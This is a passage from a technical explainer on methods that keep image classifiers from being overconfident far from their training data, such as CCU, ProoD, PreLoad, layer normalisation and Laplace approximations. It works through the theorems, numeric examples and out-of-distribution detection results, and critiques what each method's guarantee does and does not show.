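When θ is larger than σ, the exponent is negative and its magnitude grows with the square of the distance, so w tends to zero. With 784 dimensions, σ = 1, θ = 2 and λ = 1, typical in-distribution points lie about 28 units from the centre and typical outliers about 56. The weight w falls from 0.99 at r = 37.9 to 0.02 at r = 38.2, which limits a ten-class network's confidence there to at most 0.12. For full mixtures, the distance in the theorem also depends on how far apart the centres are and how far the training examples lie from them.

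If the in-distribution Gaussian were the wider one, w would tend to 1 and the ReLU classifier's overconfidence would return. Training doesn't rule this out, so after every training step Meinke and Hein reset any outlier width that has fallen below twice the largest in-distribution width. They also replace ordinary pixel distance, which they consider a poor way to compare images, with a distance based on how the training images vary. A change in a direction where the images hardly vary can count up to a thousand times as much as an equal change in the direction where they vary most.

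The shape of the Gaussians determines CCU's behaviour only at large distances. CCU learns from Tiny Images to recognise ordinary outliers, as OE does, with similar results. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, CCU's AUROC was 0.982 on house numbers and 0.942 on CIFAR-100 photographs, compared with 0.988 and 0.953 for OE. For a CIFAR-100 classifier, CCU did better on smoothed noise, with an AUROC of 0.946 compared with 0.869 for OE.

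The formula also bounds confidence throughout a ball around an input. Meinke and Hein took 200 uniform-noise images per task and found the largest ball around each in which CCU's confidence provably stays at or below 1.1 times the even split. They searched the same balls for images on which another method's confidence exceeded its own median on normal images. For OE, they found such an image in every ball on all five tasks. For a version of ACET trained on altered Tiny Images, they found one in at most 3.5% of the balls. CCU's certificate determined the size and shape of these balls, so the comparison favours CCU. Meinke and colleagues later judged Gaussian mixtures too weak to give guarantees close to the data on complex image tasks.

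### A discriminator with negative output weights

ProoD also uses the mixture, but takes w from the small discriminator that provides its neighbourhood certificates. This discriminator is also a ReLU network, so its confidence normally approaches 1 along a ray. Its negative output weights ensure that the prediction there is "out".

Theorem 1 of Meinke and colleagues gives conditions under which the probability of each of the K classes tends to 1/K along the ray from the origin through a nonzero input x. The discriminator's last hidden layer must use the ordinary rectifier, not the leaky version that lets a fraction of each negative number through, and the discriminator's output weights must all be negative. The ray eventually stays in a region where the outputs of the last hidden layer at a point z are Uz + d, for a constant matrix U and vector d. The theorem also requires that Ux ≠ 0.

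1. At βx, the last hidden layer's outputs are βUx + d. A rectified output can't be negative, so no entry of Ux can be negative either.
2. Since Ux isn't zero, at least one entry is positive, and that unit's output grows without limit.
3. Its output weight is negative, so the discriminator's output g falls without limit and p(in|βx) tends to zero.
4. The mixture then gives every class a probability of 1/K, however certain the classifier has become.

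The earlier two-input example, with h = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂ + 1) and g = 0.4 − 2h, illustrates the theorem and its exception. Along the ray through (0.5, 0.4), g is −1.6 − 1.2β, so the discriminator's estimate p(in|βx) falls from 0.06 at β = 1 to about one in a million at β = 10. Along the ray through (1, 3), however, the hidden unit is inactive from β = 1 onwards, so Ux is zero, g stays at 0.4 and p(in|βx) stays at 0.60. A ten-class network's confidence can then approach 0.64.

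In that tiny network, the condition fails for half of all directions. ProoD's discriminator has 128 units in its last hidden layer, and the condition fails only in directions along which none of them grows. Meinke and colleagues searched for such rays from 100 starting points, moving each point over a sphere of radius 100, and then one of radius 1,000, in whatever direction raised g. On all the resulting rays, p(in|βx) still fell to zero. This doesn't rule out exceptions, but it is better evidence than a random sample of directions because the search targeted the rays most likely to be exceptions.

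Even on an exceptional ray, ProoD's confidence can't approach 1. The hidden outputs are never negative and the output weights are all negative, so g never exceeds the constant in the output layer. The resulting limit on confidence may be weak, though, because ProoD adds 3 to this constant for CIFAR-10, which would raise the limit in the example from 0.64 to 0.97.

Meinke and colleagues also moved away from CIFAR-100 photographs in random directions. Averaged over 100 such paths, confidence approached 1 for every method they plotted except ProoD and GOOD. GOOD has no guarantee at large distances, but its last hidden layer was entirely inactive in every distant region they examined. This is one of the possible exceptions to the ReLU theorem, and the result shows that it can occur in a trained image classifier.

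### An extra class whose logit grows faster

An ordinary "none of these" class fails when another class has a steeper logit. Rashid and colleagues prevent this in PreLoad, short for "producing larger logits away from data". Let G(x) be the vector of features in the last hidden layer. The original classes have the usual logits, w_c · G(x) + b_c, while the extra class has

f_none(x) = w_none · G(x)² + b_none

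where the square applies to each feature separately and every entry of w_none is positive. In the last region of a ray, the features are affine in the scaling factor t. If any of them grows, the extra logit eventually increases like t², faster than the original logits, which increase at most like t. This removes the premise of affine logits. Any larger even power would also work.

Far from the data, the network therefore becomes certain of the extra "none" class instead of splitting its probability evenly. Rashid and colleagues train this class on auxiliary images, but the guarantee depends only on the restriction on its weights.

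The guarantee alone doesn't determine where "none" takes over. Suppose a network has a single feature G, which is 10 on familiar images. One class has the logit G, the extra class "none" has 0.01G², and the other logits are zero. On a familiar image, the first two logits are 10 and 1. If scaling the image makes G five times as large, they become 50 and 25, and the network is more certain of the original class. "None" overtakes it only when G exceeds 100. In general, the original class's lead over "none" is at most a downward parabola in the length of G, so the lead is limited, but it can still be large enough for near-certainty. In this example it peaks at 25, which allows a confidence of about 1 − 10⁻¹¹. Suitable training outliers could bring the changeover closer by increasing w_none.

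Squaring the features doesn't help if they stay constant along a ray, because the logits are then constant too, and the logit for "none" may not be the largest. For instance, if the logits are 7 for one class, 0 for nine others and −3 for "none", confidence stays at 0.99 however far the input moves along the ray. This is compatible with Rashid and colleagues' Theorem 4, which states only that the limit of the confidence in each original class is below 1.

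Their Theorem 6 makes the stronger claim that "none" wins along almost every ray. In each region, G(x) = Vx + a for a matrix V and vector a, and the theorem assumes that Vx has no identical entries. This rules out constant features when there are two or more of them. But any two inactive units both have an entry of zero, so the condition is very restrictive for a layer of rectified units. The growth argument only needs Vx to have at least one nonzero entry in the region where the ray ends, which is essentially ProoD's condition.

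### Bounded logits after layer normalisation

Confidence can approach 1 only if one logit's lead over all the others grows without limit. Rashid and colleagues point out that layer normalisation prevents this. For each input separately, it subtracts the mean of a layer's outputs and divides by their standard deviation. The normalised outputs are bounded however large the input is, and so are the logits computed from them. A connection that bypassed the normalisation would remove these bounds on the logits.

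Layer normalisation stops confidence from getting arbitrarily close to 1 but doesn't make it low, because bounded logits can still be far apart. With 100 units, the normalised vector has a length of at most 10. If an output layer follows directly and the weight vectors of two classes differ by a vector of length 2, the gap between their logits can reach 20 before any offsets are added. With only two classes, that gap gives a confidence of 0.999999998.

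The normalisation could, however, extend learned low confidence along a ray. If the layers before it have no offsets, multiplying an image by 10,000 multiplies their outputs by 10,000, and the division cancels this almost exactly. An outlier whose predicted probabilities are split evenly between the classes would then keep that split at nearly every larger scale, but an overconfident prediction would persist in the same way. Rashid and colleagues didn't test this.

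Batch normalisation doesn't have the same effect. After training, it normally uses a fixed mean and standard deviation estimated from the training data, so a far-away input stays far away.

### Averaging over uncertain weights

Bayesian methods replace the single set of weights with a distribution and average the predictions. For two classes, the approximation that Kristiadi and colleagues use is

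confidence ≈ 1/(1 + e^(−|z|)), with z = m/√(1 + πs²/8)

where m is the mean logit gap and s is its standard deviation. In the simpler version of their method, only the last layer's weights are uncertain. They have a mean vector μ and a covariance matrix Σ whose smallest eigenvalue is λ_min. As an input moves away along a ray, |z| approaches a limit no greater than

‖μ‖ / √(πλ_min/8)

If μ has length 2 and λ_min is 1, this is 3.19, so the confidence far away is at most 0.96. Raising λ_min to 100 lowers that upper bound to 0.58.

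But the same bound holds for every input, because the mean gap is at most ‖μ‖ times the length of the feature vector and s is at least √λ_min times that length. A covariance large enough to keep confidence below 0.58 far from the data would also keep it below 0.58 on the training data. The theorem bounds confidence away from 1, but it doesn't by itself show that a network can have high confidence near its data and low confidence elsewhere.

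Kristiadi and colleagues applied a Laplace approximation, which centres a Gaussian on the trained weights and takes its spread from the curvature of the loss. In a classifier for two CIFAR-10 classes, this reduced average confidence on uniform noise scaled by 100 from 98.9% to 50.6%, almost the ideal 50%. It also reduced average confidence on normal images from 96.3% to 76.4%. The method doesn't change which of the two classes the network chooses.

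They have no proof for more than two classes. The table gives average confidence on uniform noise scaled by 2,000. The last column uses an approximation that covers every layer.

| Task | Even split | Ordinary training | Last-layer Laplace | All-layer Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 55.6% |
| SVHN | 10% | 98.7% | 27.5% | 62.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 98.7% | 17.4% | 61.8% |
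| CIFAR-100 | 1% | 99.5% | 5.9% | 37.1% |

The last-layer version failed on MNIST, with an AUROC of 0.096, although the paper concludes that all its Bayesian methods perform well on these inputs. A network with a Gaussian process as its last layer had an average confidence between 43% and 59% on the same four tests, far above what an even split across the classes would give.

These results also depend on outliers. Kristiadi and colleagues chose the spread of the prior distribution over the weights to favor high confidence on held-out normal images and low confidence on unscaled uniform noise. This uses far less information from the outliers than training on them does, because it sets only one number.

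Confidence tends to one half only if s grows faster than m. For example, if the variance s² grew with the cube of the distance, m/s would shrink towards zero. The same group meant their infinite-feature extension to correct the remaining overconfidence. Rashid and colleagues describe its performance on nearby outliers as more of an afterthought.

### Success far away and on ordinary images

A method can give low confidence at large distances and still be poor at detecting ordinary outliers. The clearest example is DDU (deep deterministic uncertainty), which Rashid and colleagues used as a comparison. It trains a classifier in the usual way, fits a Gaussian mixture to the features of the training data, and scores a new input by the density of its features. This density falls towards zero as the features grow along a ray. But DDU doesn't alter the softmax, so a system that uses the classifier's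 confidence would still get a value close to 1.

PreLoad and DDU both had an FPR95 of 0.0% on all five tasks when tested on noise moved by a factor of 10,000, along rays and in random directions. The next table gives FPR95 on outliers with pixel values in the usual range, averaged over six families.

| Task | Ordinary training | DDU | OE | "None" class | PreLoad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10.9% | 47.7% | 5.5% | 3.3% | 6.6% |
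| Fashion-MNIST | 70.6% | 35.1% | 31.7% | 2.2% | 2.3% |
| SVHN | 23.7% | 8.0% | 1.7% | 2.1% | 1.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 51.1% | 38.0% | 11.7% | 5.7% | 6.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.2% | 66.0% | 60.2% | 27.5% | 25.9% |

DDU has a perfect far-away score, but its FPR95 is 38.0% for CIFAR-10 and 66.0% for CIFAR-100, compared with 6.0% and 25.9% for PreLoad. On MNIST, DDU accepts over four times as many ordinary outliers as a threshold on the plain classifier's confidence does. A likely reason is that ordinary outliers can produce features of the usual size, in places where the Gaussian mixture still has a high density. DDU was also trained without outliers, whereas OE, the "none" class and PreLoad all used the same 300,000 outlier images, so its design isn't the only cause of its poor results.

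The comparison between PreLoad and the plain "none" class is cleaner, because both train an extra class on the same outliers. On the two CIFAR tasks, their results on ordinary images differ by less than the error bars. Far from the data, the plain version's results varied between training runs, while PreLoad rejected everything. Squaring the features therefore seems to make PreLoad reject inputs far from the data, but to contribute little to its detection of ordinary outliers, which comes from the auxiliary images.

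The averages in the table include uniform noise and smoothed noise, two of the easier families for a network trained on real images. If PreLoad's CIFAR-100 classifier rejected all the noise, its 25.9% average over all six families would mean an average of 39% over the other four. The far-away tests use a factor of 10,000, where a squared feature can easily dominate. They don't show whether PreLoad first becomes overconfident at a smaller factor, such as 5 or 50, as the one-feature example does.
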